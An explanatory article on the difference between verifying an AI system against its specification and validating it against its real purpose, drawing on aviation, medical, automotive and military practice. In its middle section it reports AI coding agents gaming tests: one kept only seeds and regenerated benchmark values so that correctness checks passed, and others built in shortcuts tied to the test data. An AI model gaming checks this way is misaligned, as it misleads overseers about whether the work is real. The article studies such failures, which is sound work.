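# AI systems that meet their specification but fail their intended purpose

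## What is the difference between verification and validation?

Engineers verify a product by checking that it conforms to its written specification, and validate it by checking that it serves its intended purpose for its real users in the place where they use it. Suppose a hospital orders doors 90 centimetres wide and the joiner delivers them at that width. The doors pass verification, but if the hospital's beds are a metre wide, they fail validation. Measuring the doors against the order again would not reveal the problem, because the order specified the wrong width.

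Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can fail in the same way. An AI system's specification is the record of what it must do, which may be a list of rules, a formula, a set of labelled examples, a suite of tests or a document about how it should behave. Its intended purpose is what the people responsible for it and the people it serves want it to achieve, much of which is never written down.

Engineers often teach the distinction with two questions that the software engineer Barry Boehm posed in 1984. As worded in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, the validation question is "am I building the right product?" and the verification question is "am I building the product right?"

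Under the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, a company verifies that the results of its design work meet the requirements it started from, and validates that the finished product meets the requirements of its intended use. Under the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, a software standard that Florence quotes in a briefing on independent reviews, developers verify the output of each phase of a project against the conditions they set at the start of that phase. For example, they check the design against the requirements, and later the code against the design.

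Some official definitions blur the difference between verification and validation. An older IEEE glossary defined validation as finding out whether software satisfies its specified requirements, which is actually verification. Armstrong (2011) complained about this loss of distinction in slides for systems engineers titled *Validation: Losing its Differentiation*. Armstrong ties verification to evidence from the requirements database and validation to evidence from trials in operation or in the field. The source of the evidence is probably the easiest way to tell them apart in practice. A system has not yet been validated if all the evidence for it comes from comparing it with documents that its makers wrote.

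### Learned models and their tests

"Validation" has a different meaning in machine learning. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting data rather than from hand-written rules. Its developers might show it a hundred thousand labelled X-rays and adjust millions of internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. They keep other examples back to check whether it has learned anything that applies beyond those X-rays. During development, they use some of these, called the "validation set", to choose between versions of the model, such as versions that differ in size or in when training stopped. They use the rest, the test set, only at the end to score the version they chose.

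Developers use both portions for verification, not validation, in Boehm's sense. They compare the model's outputs with answers recorded in advance, which serve as the specification. The same is true of most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models.

Suppose a held-out test set has *n* examples drawn independently from the same source as the inputs the model will receive in use, and nobody used them during development. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the test set is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*) of the error rate in use. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this gives a tight bound of about 1.4 percentage points. But the guarantee depends on the test examples and the inputs in use coming from the same source, and the test set contains no evidence about whether they do.

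### What a verification theorem covers

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the general form of a verification theorem about an AI system: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. An engineer can prove such a theorem correctly and still end up with a bad system. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, in which case the theorem gives no assurance about what the system will do there, or ψ may be the wrong requirements.

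Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong requirement ψ with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its own container, its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The requirement should have concerned the cleanliness of the floor. They also describe a mixed case, in which satisfying ψ does harm only because φ has failed, so the problem with ψ would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

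They think the specification ψ itself cannot be verified, at least not directly. "Beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition, so there is nothing to prove ψ against.

The assumptions that a proof makes about a system's environment, φ, are a bigger worry for AI than for ordinary software. The correctness of an ordinary program depends on a model of the computer it runs on, and engineers know that model well. A robot's φ has to describe kitchens or streets, which its designers know only in part. Designers use machine learning partly because they lack that knowledge, and learning makes it even harder to prove that the system meets its specification.

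### Warsaw, 1993

This can happen without a learned model or even a very complicated program. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt with 70 people on board, ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. The relevant rules were a few lines of hand-written logic, which are set out in the official accident report (transcribed by the University of Bielefeld, 1996).

After touchdown, an A320 slows down using ground spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift), thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in flight could make the aircraft crash, so the designers locked them until the sensors registered a landing. The spoilers would extend only if each main landing gear carried at least 6,300 kilograms, enough to compress its shock absorber, or if the wheels on both gears turned faster than the equivalent of 72 knots. The reversers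 would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both gears were compressed. The pilots could not override either lock.

A weather front was crossing the airport that afternoon. The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, an abrupt change in wind, and added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. By touchdown they had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the operating limit of 10 knots.

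The right gear touched the runway 770 metres past its start. The left gear registered nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The two weight thresholds together were only about a fifth of the aircraft's 58.9 tonnes, but the wings were still producing lift at that speed, and the bank had put the load on one side. The wheel-speed condition failed as well. According to the University of Bielefeld, this was because the runway was flooded and the tyres, with so little weight on them, slid on the water and never got up to speed.

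The crew had selected full reverse thrust about five seconds before the left gear registered, but nothing happened. When the locks opened, 1,275 of the runway's 2,800 metres remained. The wheel brakes, which had their own wheel-speed condition, started working about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One pilot and one passenger died.

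The investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, not to the software. They found that the tailwind was clear from the instruments and that abandoning the landing to try again was justified and still feasible. They also found that the crew's options were limited by the design of the braking logic and by a manual with too little information on landing distances at higher speeds.

Still, the locks worked as specified and would have correctly passed any test against that specification. This is the mixed case that Russell and colleagues describe. Here ψ is "no spoilers or reversers until both gears bear weight" (or, for the spoilers, until the wheels spin), and φ is the unwritten assumption that an aircraft on the runway will meet that condition almost at once. On a dry runway at normal speed, φ holds and the rule is harmless. But φ was false when the aircraft made a fast, lopsided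 touchdown on a flooded runway, and obeying ψ kept the spoilers shut even though the aircraft was already on the ground.

### Three gaps

The letters φ and ψ stand for what engineers assume or require. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) adds letters for what people want and for how the world actually is. Its running example is a key-value store, a simple database that stores each piece of data under a key and returns it on request.

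| Symbol | Meaning | In the key-value store |
|---|---|---|
| R | Requirements: the recorded constraints on behaviour (the ψ of Russell and colleagues) | What a read must return, consistency rules, a speed goal |
| M | Environment model: the conditions the testers assume (their φ) | Type of machine, kinds of failure, a test workload |
| P | Implementation: the code under assessment | The store that an AI agent wrote |
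| E | Evaluator: the procedure that accepts or rejects P | A test suite and a speed measurement |
| I | Intent: what the responsible people want, recorded or not | A store that gives clients back their data |
| W | The real world in which P will run | Real clients with data of every sort |

Developers, human or AI, revise a program until it passes an evaluation based on its requirements and a model of its environment. At best, passing establishes that the program meets those requirements under the modelled conditions. Users need the program to serve its intended purpose in the real world. To conclude that it does, we must also assume that the model covers every real-world condition that could make a difference, and that the requirements permit only behaviour that the people who set the purpose would accept.

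Each premise can fail, and each failure has a name. The **requirement gap** is the difference between R and I. It may come from an omission, an ambiguity, a conflict between two requirements, or a change in what people want since R was written. The **environment gap** is the difference between M and W. Krentsel and colleagues call it the "model gap", but they have to explain that "model" does not mean a language model, so "environment gap" seems better.

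The **evaluation gap** arises a step earlier than those premises, when E accepts P even though P breaks R under conditions that M allows, usually because the tests did not cover them. Engineers can in principle close this gap, since a sound proof covers every case for a fixed R and M. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can, in general, certify that the requirement gap or the environment gap is closed for a system in an open and changing world.

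A false acceptance occurs when E passes a P that would violate I under some relevant condition in W. Some failures in use start differently. A program for graphics chips may satisfy everyone at release and then crash months later because a driver update has left it with less memory. In that case, E's verdict was correct at release, but W later changed.

### The store that did not store

The key-value case comes from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). Liu and colleagues built Jitskit, a pipeline in which AI coding agents write an entire key-value store from scratch to suit one particular job. The agents propose a design, write it, test it for correctness and speed, and try again. Liu and colleagues chose key-value stores partly because correctness looked easy to check, since a read must return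 exactly the bytes last written under that key. They report that an agent got round this check, although earlier in the paper they describe it as too simple to get round.

1. The benchmark, a standard one called YCSB, needs millions of values to write into the store. It generates them by formula, so that each value follows from its key and a small seed, a starting number for a pseudo-random generator.
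2. The agents spent about 12 rounds without raising the throughput, the number of operations the store completes per second.
3. The coding agent then produced a version that discarded the values. For each key it kept only a 16-byte seed, and on every read it ran the benchmark's formula again and returned the result.
4. The returned bytes matched what the benchmark had written, so the correctness checks passed. Throughput rose about sixfold.
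5. A human reviewer, surprised by the size of the gain, read the code and found a pseudo-random generator in the part that handles reads.

The store was fast because it kept only seeds, which all fit in memory, so it no longer had to fetch values from disk. In the main YCSB-style experiments, Liu and colleagues used 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 gigabytes, with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. Seeds for the same number of keys take 4 gigabytes.

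Krentsel and colleagues attribute the failure to two gaps. The requirement gap is that R omitted the need for the store to keep whatever values its clients supply. Few people would think to write that down, and they admit that they had not. The environment gap is that M contained predictable values, while real clients store photographs, passwords and shopping baskets, which no formula can regenerate. The evaluation gap played no part, because E correctly checked P against R under M.

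Whether there was a requirement gap here is open to argument. Liu and colleagues' sample requirement card already has reads returning the "last Upsert", where an upsert is a write that inserts or updates a value. If that entry applies to any value a client might write, it rules the trick out, because a store that keeps only seeds would return the wrong bytes for a photograph. In that case R was adequate and the environment gap caused the whole failure. If the entry applies only to the values in the accompanying workload, then R does leave storage out. The card doesn't make clear which reading was intended, and such ambiguity is itself one source of requirement gaps.

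Another bug from the same project shows how an evaluation gap could have arisen. In one run, the coding agent changed how the store overwrites a value with another of equal size, which meant a reader could receive a value that was half old and half new. R explicitly forbade such torn reads, and M included many threads working at once. The fault appeared about once in 225 million reads, and Jitskit's test suite was large enough to catch it. The store would almost certainly have passed a suite of only a million reads, even though nothing was wrong with R or M.

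Suppose the engineers repair only R, by adding a line that requires the store to preserve arbitrary values. The benchmark still generates its values by formula, so the seed-only store still returns the right bytes for all of them and E still accepts it. If the engineers also declared in M that values are arbitrary but left the test generator unchanged, the problem would become an evaluation gap, because P would violate R under conditions that M allows and the tests would not detect it.

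If they instead repair only M, by filling the values with fresh random bytes that the agent cannot know in advance, this particular trick stops working. But R still omits the requirement to store what clients supply, and an agent under pressure to raise throughput may well neglect it in some other way. For example, Liu and colleagues found that where a specification named a single value size, some of Jitskit's finished designs had that size built in and silently cut or padded anything else. Testing with random bytes of the expected length would not reveal this flaw.

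It is also easy to make test data only partly realistic. For one experiment, Liu and colleagues replayed a record of real requests to a photo service run by the Chinese company Tencent. They also gave the task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without Jitskit's additional checks. It produced a store that kept only a prefix for each key and recomputed the value on every read, which is nearly the same shortcut as before. Although the pattern of requests was real, the values must still have been computable.

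Krentsel and colleagues therefore propose that the engineers write the storage requirement into R and switch the benchmark to unpredictable values. The engineers may add a monitor that compares returned values with the originals while the store is in use. They would release the new version to a small group of users first. Liu and colleagues would also restart the store in the middle of a test and limit its memory, to check that the data is actually stored.

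In another run, on a workload recorded at Meta, the coding agent noticed that all the keys were consecutive whole numbers. It used each key directly as a position in a list, skipping the usual step of hashing (scrambling keys so that any kind of key can be assigned a position). With text keys, the store would have returned wrong data without warning. A test that shuffled the keys exposed the shortcut, and the proper design that replaced it was 17% slower. But if the store's owner knows that the keys will always be consecutive whole numbers, Liu and colleagues would add that fact to the workload description and accept the faster code as a legitimate optimisation rather than a cheat.

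## How do aviation, medicine, car making and the military keep the two apart?

One reviewer discovered the seed-only store by reading the code after finding its speed surprising. Industries whose products can kill people try not to rely on such luck. They decide in advance who checks the requirements, who checks the product, what each check compares, and where it takes place.

### The V-model

Many engineers draw this work as a V. They write increasingly detailed documents down the left side until they reach code or parts. They then put the parts together up the right side, testing each assembly against the document at the same height on the left. Engineers in Germany and the United States developed the diagram independently in the 1980s.

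The entries below use the spoiler lock on the Airbus A320 in Warsaw to illustrate how the levels pair up. They are simplified and are not taken from Airbus's documents.

| Level | Document on the left | Check on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Crews can stop the aircraft after landing, and spoilers never open in flight | Does the aircraft stop on real runways? |
| System requirement | Spoilers extend only if both gears carry 6,300 kilograms or both sets of wheels turn at 72 knots | Do the spoilers obey this rule? |
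| Design | Which sensors and computers take part, and what signals they exchange | Do they exchange those signals? |
| Code | What each routine computes from its inputs | Does the routine return the right output? |

The lower three rows are verification, which the lock would have passed, and the top row is validation. To catch the problem during validation, test pilots would have had to land fast and banked, with a tailwind, on a flooded runway. Few test pilots would deliberately attempt that. Even if they had caught the problem, Airbus would already have produced a design, a computer and a program based on the rule.

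Engineers therefore also validate requirements on the left side of the V, before they build anything. They might show the rule to airline pilots, look through reports of past landings, or simulate thousands of touchdowns in bad weather. These checks cost less than a flight test and can cover conditions too dangerous to fly. They don't replace the top row, though, because they cover only the conditions reviewers think of.

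Some fields also require independent reviewers. An engineer who misreads "both gears" as "either gear" will write the wrong code and then a test that expects the wrong behaviour, so the test will pass. Someone else reading the requirement would probably notice the mistake. Under IEEE 1012, full independence means that the reviewers choose their own methods, report to different managers and control their own budget, so that the managers of a late project cannot cut the review short.

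Independent review helps more with verification than with validation. Even independent reviewers cannot easily see what a requirements document leaves out if they work only from that document. They need access to the users or the place where the system is used to find what is missing.

### Who checks, and where

Aviation, medicine, car making and the military all follow some version of the V, but they give the checks to different people.

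| Field | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Manufacturers and suppliers test software against its requirements, in laboratories and on the aircraft's computers | System engineers and specialists judge whether the requirements are right and complete, through analysis, simulation and trials |
| Medical devices | The manufacturer compares the design with measurable requirements, mostly on the bench | The manufacturer tests production units against users' needs, in real or simulated use |
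| Cars | Manufacturers and suppliers test against safety requirements and known dangerous scenarios, in simulation and on rigs and tracks | The manufacturer looks for unacceptable risk in the whole vehicle, including unforeseen scenarios, partly on public roads |
| US military | The programme office and contractor test against technical specifications, in laboratories and on instrumented ranges | Separate test agencies have ordinary troops use the system under realistic combat conditions |

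### Aircraft

Companies that write flight software follow a standard called DO-178C. They break the requirements they receive from system engineers into more detailed ones and write code to satisfy each. As Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains, they must be able to trace every requirement to source code and all source code back to a requirement. This helps them find missing functions and code that may do something nobody asked for.

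The tests must come from the requirements too. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski warns against tools that generate tests by analysing the code, since they risk "testing what the code does rather than checking what it's supposed to do". After running the requirement-based tests, engineers measure how much of the code the tests exercised. If no test reached a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

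The amount of checking aircraft software needs depends on the worst effect a failure could have. At level A, a failure could destroy the aircraft, and someone other than the author must do the checking for 30 of the 71 objectives. At level D, where the effects are minor, this applies to 2 of the 26 objectives. Level E software has no objectives because it has no effect on safety.

A company can meet all 71 objectives of DO-178C, the aviation software standard, and still have the wrong requirements. In *Explicate ’78*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument that following the standard makes software safe. They observe that the argument depends on the system requirements and a separate safety process, both outside the standard.

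System engineers who follow a companion standard, ARP4754, validate that each requirement is correct and that the set is complete. DO-254, the standard for aircraft electronics, has a similar definition of validation, which Siemens quotes in a white paper as "determining that the requirements are the correct requirements".

In aviation, "validation" usually means checking the requirements rather than trying out the finished product. Armstrong's test for validation depends on where the evidence comes from. Some of this work hardly passes, because experts are judging documents. Flight tests and incident reports from airlines provide the evidence from operation.

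This system does not catch every error. DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016), in *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, studied eight real scenarios and surveyed specialists at Boeing and elsewhere. The first of their four root causes is "incomplete, incorrect, or missing requirements", and the second is the incorrect implementation of correct ones. Because they looked for events in which requirements may have played a part, their list does not measure how common such errors are, but it does show that they occur even in an industry that validates requirements as a formal step. DeSalvo and Fogarty think the growing integration of aircraft systems makes these errors harder to catch, and recommend more analysis of how systems affect one another.

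### Medical devices

Until February 2026, US medical device makers designed products under a rule called 21 CFR 820.30. A manufacturer turned users' needs into "design inputs" (measurable requirements) and produced "design outputs" such as drawings and code. Design verification confirmed that the outputs met the inputs. Design validation ensured that the device met users' needs and its intended uses, and had to include tests of production units, or their equivalents, in actual or simulated use.

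An engineer can verify on a bench that an intravenous drug pump delivers 5 millilitres an hour to within 5%. To validate the pump, the manufacturer might have nurses set up production pumps in a mock ward, with alarms sounding and colleagues interrupting. The manufacturer might find that some nurses enter 50 when they mean 5.0, even though the pump delivers the rate they enter.

On 2 February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced most of the text of its medical device quality regulation with the international standard ISO 13485. The distinction between verification and validation is nearly the same: manufacturers still verify design outputs against design inputs, and validate representative products against their intended use. Some details are stricter. Manufacturers must set acceptance criteria in advance and justify their choice of test units. If a device connects to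 other devices, they must also verify it while it is connected.

Two explicit provisions of the old rule did not carry over to the ISO standard. The ISO clause on validation does not mention actual or simulated use, although it requires clinical or performance evaluations where regulations require them. The old rule also required every design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review, whereas the ISO clause on reviews calls only for specialists and the departments concerned. Practice may not change much, because separate FDA guidance still recommends tests with users.

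In both versions the manufacturer does both checks and the regulator inspects the evidence. US medical laboratories add a modest but direct check for an environment gap. A laboratory that adopts an FDA-approved test need not repeat the manufacturer's validation, but it must confirm the test's accuracy on its own premises and check that the manufacturer's normal range suits its own patients.

### Cars

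Car makers use separate standards for two sources of danger. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken wire or a software bug that makes a car brake at full force on a motorway. Engineers rate the resulting hazards by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. They then derive safety requirements, verify the parts against them, and validate the safety goals on the complete vehicle.

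ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed. For example, if a camera and its software mistake a bridge's shadow for an obstacle, the car may brake hard even though no part has failed. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because the steering assistance seems so capable. The Warsaw landing would fall under this standard if it had involved a car, since the spoiler lock did not malfunction.

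Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios into a grid:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the system copes, and tests confirm it | Area 2: engineers know of the danger and must reduce it |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has considered it, but it does no harm | Area 3: nobody has considered it, and it could hurt someone |

Car makers shrink area 2 by improving the system or restricting its use. They might, for instance, retrain the camera software on shadows, or switch the function off when the sun is low. Because they already know the scenarios in area 2, they can write a test for each one, which makes this work close to verification.

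Engineers can't write a test for a scenario that no one has thought of. To shrink area 3, they drive long distances in varied conditions, generate random scenarios in simulation and study accidents. Once they discover a scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2, where they can work on it. This is validation, and it can only limit the remaining risk. If a car covers *n* hours of representative driving without a hazardous event, and such events occur independently at a constant rate, then the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour with 95% confidence. To support a claim of fewer than one event per million hours, engineers would need three million hours without a hazardous event, and a change to the software or the roads could undermine the result. Several accidents with automated cars have involved scenarios that the cars' designers had left out.

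### Weapons

The US military separates the two checks most sharply. In developmental testing, engineers from the programme office and the contractor check whether a system meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, typical military users try the system in the field under realistic combat conditions to find out whether it is effective and suitable for combat. A radar may detect a target at the specified range in developmental testing but fail operational testing because a tired crew cannot keep up with its false alarms.

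US law protects this second check. A major programme generally cannot go beyond low-rate production until operational testing is complete. The contractor's staff may take part in the testing only in roles they would also have when the system is in service. An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as operational testing. The official who oversees the testing reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense.

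This independence takes money and time, and operational tests come late, when changes are expensive. Independence also depends on political support. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the oversight office cut to 46 staff, about half its previous size.

### Fitting learned models into the V

Learned models cause problems near the bottom of the V. Each routine in an ordinary program exists to satisfy some requirement. A neural network is a learned model built from layers of simple arithmetic units, and its behaviour comes from thousands or billions of numbers called weights, but no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

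Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that test coverage also fails as a measure for neural networks. Every unit in a network does some work on every input, so a single test can exercise all of them. A coverage score of 100%, which is hard to reach for ordinary software, therefore means almost nothing for a neural network.

SAE International and EUROCAE, standards bodies in the United States and Europe, formed a joint committee in 2019 to deal with this in aviation. Their draft standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, adds a second V to make a W. Engineers follow one V for the data and the trained model, and the other for installing the model in the aircraft's hardware and software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, validation in the draft means checking that the model's requirements are correct,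 complete and suitable for their intended purpose, while verification means checking the data sets and the trained model against those requirements.

The data sets here must be verified, but they also serve as part of the specification. The safety assessor exida (2025) says in slides on AI assessment that training data "specifies the behavior" of a model. Assessors must then confirm that there is enough data, that it covers the whole range of operating conditions, and that people use the model in scenarios that match the data. Only the last of these depends on what happens after release.

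Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses the environment gap. Applicants define an operational design domain, which gives the conditions the model must handle, such as weather, brightness or camera blur, as ranges of parameters. Experts check whether the list is correct and complete. The system should detect inputs outside the domain and respond safely. Applicants also set metrics and thresholds in advance for checking whether their design assumptions still hold in service. In the notation of Krentsel and colleagues, applicants write down M, have experts compare it with W, and keep comparing the two in service. EASA concedes that checking the limits of the domain is much harder for images or speech than for a few numerical readings.

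EASA also suggests estimating a model's error in operation by adding a margin for new inputs to its error on known data, and warns that such estimates are averages. Suppose a runway detector is wrong 1% of the time overall. If fog makes up 2% of its inputs, it could be wrong 30% of the time in fog and 0.4% of the time otherwise. Applicants should therefore look for the parts of the domain where errors are concentrated.

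Because of the remaining uncertainty, both the agency and the committee have limited what learned models may do. EASA's guidance initially rules them out at the two most critical levels. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the draft, describes a first edition that goes no higher than level C. That edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use. It leaves out human factors, so a company could follow it completely and still need other evidence that pilots can work with the model.

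The FAA has started with individual projects. In one, Collins Aerospace replaced a slow conventional algorithm for recommending cruising altitudes with a small neural network. The function is at level D, the pilot makes the decision, and the FAA agreed on how Collins could show compliance. This was probably an easy case, because the old algorithm could presumably supply a right answer for any input, whereas a network that looks for people in the sea has no such algorithm to be checked against.

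Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about ED-324's emphasis on process. The FAA would rather see evidence about the deployed model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and whether the data cover every valid input. This evidence is more useful than proof that a team followed the right steps, but it is still mostly verification because it compares the model with written requirements.

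In early December 2026, the aviation rules are still unfinished. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December, moved from June. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that, as of September 2026, EASA had not yet published its responses to comments or a second proposal that would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also invited comments on expanded guidance that adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that act with little or no human intervention.

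Car makers can already follow ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, which extends the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It gives guidance on safety requirements, data quality, testing and the argument that a system is safe enough. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues before there is agreement on a full standard. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists a broader standard on safety and AI, ISO 22440, as still in draft.

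In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI in medical devices. It says manufacturers should validate performance under real-world conditions and keep training and test data independent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on FDA draft guidance on artificial intelligence-enabled device software functions*. The FDA also warns in the draft that it and AI developers use the word "validation" differently, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*. A company that missed the difference could submit results from tuning its model as evidence that its device works for patients.

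The draft, as reproduced by Innolitics, also says that a device with AI can count as substantially equivalent to an older one without it, if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Because the older device becomes part of the standard of comparison, any mismatch between it and patients' needs may carry over to the new one. Device regulators from several countries are also drafting a common approach. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) places verification, validation and clinical evaluation before deployment, and monitoring after it.

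The US military issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. The requirement to test under realistic conditions with typical users needs little change for these systems, because it never depended on tracing behaviour to parts of the design.

### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which regulates AI across most industries, defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This is narrower than what users and society want from a system. Because the provider writes the purpose down, checking a system against it is partly verification. Software that ranks job applicants could fully meet its stated purpose while leaving out something that applicants care about.

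Other parts of the Act reduce this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to consider foreseeable misuse, use data suited to the setting where people will use the system, and monitor it after release.

The intended purpose also determines which rules apply. Software intended for ranking job applicants is generally high-risk, while the same model in a recipe app is not. A company that makes an existing system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Under the new definition, a component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

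The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives the new dates, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives those for December 2026.

| From | Duties |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The original bans, such as on certain kinds of manipulation |
| August 2025 | Documentation and other duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
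| August 2026 | Transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Two more bans; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses, such as in employment, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk safety components in products under EU safety law |

So the Act does not yet require anyone to test a high-risk system against its intended purpose. Any such duties today come from older laws, such as those on medical devices.

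### Models without a stated use

All four fields assume that engineers can connect requirements to parts of the design, and that someone has said what the product is for and where people will use it. A general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, satisfies neither assumption. Its users decide what it is for after its release, and one person may ask it for a poem and then for a drug dose. Its operational design domain would have to be something like "any text that anyone might type", which gives testers no boundary to check.

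mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's June draft, describes the declared domain, meaning the conditions a system is meant to handle, as a substitute for tracing. Engineers cannot link an output to a rule, but they can show that it arose within those conditions. The draft admits language models on that basis, with limits on how critical their task may be. It excludes artificial general intelligence, which "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

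Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document their models, including their intended tasks. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These rules do not require providers to show that a model is fit for a particular job.

A model can be validated only once someone has decided what it will be used for. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters can say who will use it, for which patients, and which mistakes would be serious. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach in vehicles and robots. It proposes assessing the whole system, not just the model, and putting components around the model that engineers can specify and check separately. The paper sets out a research agenda, so the approach is still unproven, but the paper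 is surely right that a good benchmark score for a model does not establish that the system around it works.

The hospital could also borrow from the older regimes without tracing any of the AI system's weights. Its staff could try the system on the hospital's own cases, as a laboratory does with a new test, and the hospital could refuse to count simulations and the vendor's documents as a trial. It could keep the people who improve the system from choosing the final tests. It could write down its assumptions about patients and staff, and check periodically that they still hold.

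Another option is to use the model as a tool and check only its output. In September, EASA (2026) described to aviation authorities an approach in which a tool may need no approval of its own if people fully and independently verify what it produces. An engineer could then have a general-purpose model write flight software and put the code through DO-178C as if a person had written it. Engineers can trace the code to requirements, which they can't do with the model's weights. The seed-only store passed its tests, but a reviewer tracing its code would have had to ask which requirement called for a pseudo-random generator in the part that handles reads.

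## Why can a learned model pass its tests for the wrong reasons?

If a function that computes tax deductions returns the wrong amount for a single taxpayer, it has a bug, and an engineer can prove it by looking up the tax code. Christian Kästner, in the 2022 lecture slides *Model Quality 1*, contrasts this with a function that takes a scan and returns whether the patient has cancer. Nobody knows how to write down the rules for that, so developers train a model on examples instead, and they may be happy with one that is right 95% of the time.

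It is therefore unclear what the specification of a learned model is, and what a model has passed when it passes a test.

### What specifies a learned model?

*Engineering Problems in Machine Learning Systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) keeps the traditional scheme by treating the test data as the requirements and the training data as the design. Each labelled test image is then one requirement, such as "for this scan, answer cancer". Scoring the model is verification, and a model that scores 95% meets 95% of its requirements. If all the test images come from one hospital, the requirements are too narrow, and even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model works at other hospitals.

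The slides describe Kästner's "pet theory" that machine learning is requirements engineering (the work of finding out and recording what a system should do). On this view, a trained model is more like a draft specification than an attempt to satisfy one. The computer carries out the learned rule faithfully, so implementation bugs are rare. The remaining task is to check whether the rule suits the people who will use it, which is closer to validation. *A Catalogue of Concerns for Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) similarly describes a learned model as "a specification based on training data".

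Scoring a model against recorded labels is still verification in Boehm's sense, but Kästner is right that a good score doesn't settle whether the model suits its users. How good the evidence is depends on where the test data came from. If a clinic labels its last thousand scans using the criteria its doctors act on, testing a model on them comes close to validation, although it doesn't show what the doctors will do with the model's answers. A score on a public data set from another country mostly shows how well the model does on that data set.

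Vogelsang and Borg (2019) draw a practical version of this distinction in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, based on interviews with data scientists. They propose that a specification list "expected performance", which developers can check as soon as training ends, separately from "desired performance", which they can assess only once the system is in operation.

A learned model also adds to the assumptions a system depends on. Kang and Kästner (2023), in the course slides *Gathering Requirements*, discuss a lane-keeping system whose software must identify lane markings and send correct steering commands. Doing both keeps the car in its lane only if the sensors are accurate and the steering works. If a learned model finds the markings, engineers also have to assume that its training data are correct and representative of the roads the car will use. Developers often make this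 assumption by choosing a data set, without writing it down.

### Many models with the same score

Training data may not determine what a model learns, even when they are representative of the test data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline "underspecified" when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The pipeline includes the data, the type of model and the training procedure. These models may behave very differently outside that domain, though developers usually treat them as interchangeable.

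D'Amour and colleagues introduce the problem with an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people *I* changes at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − *I*/*D*

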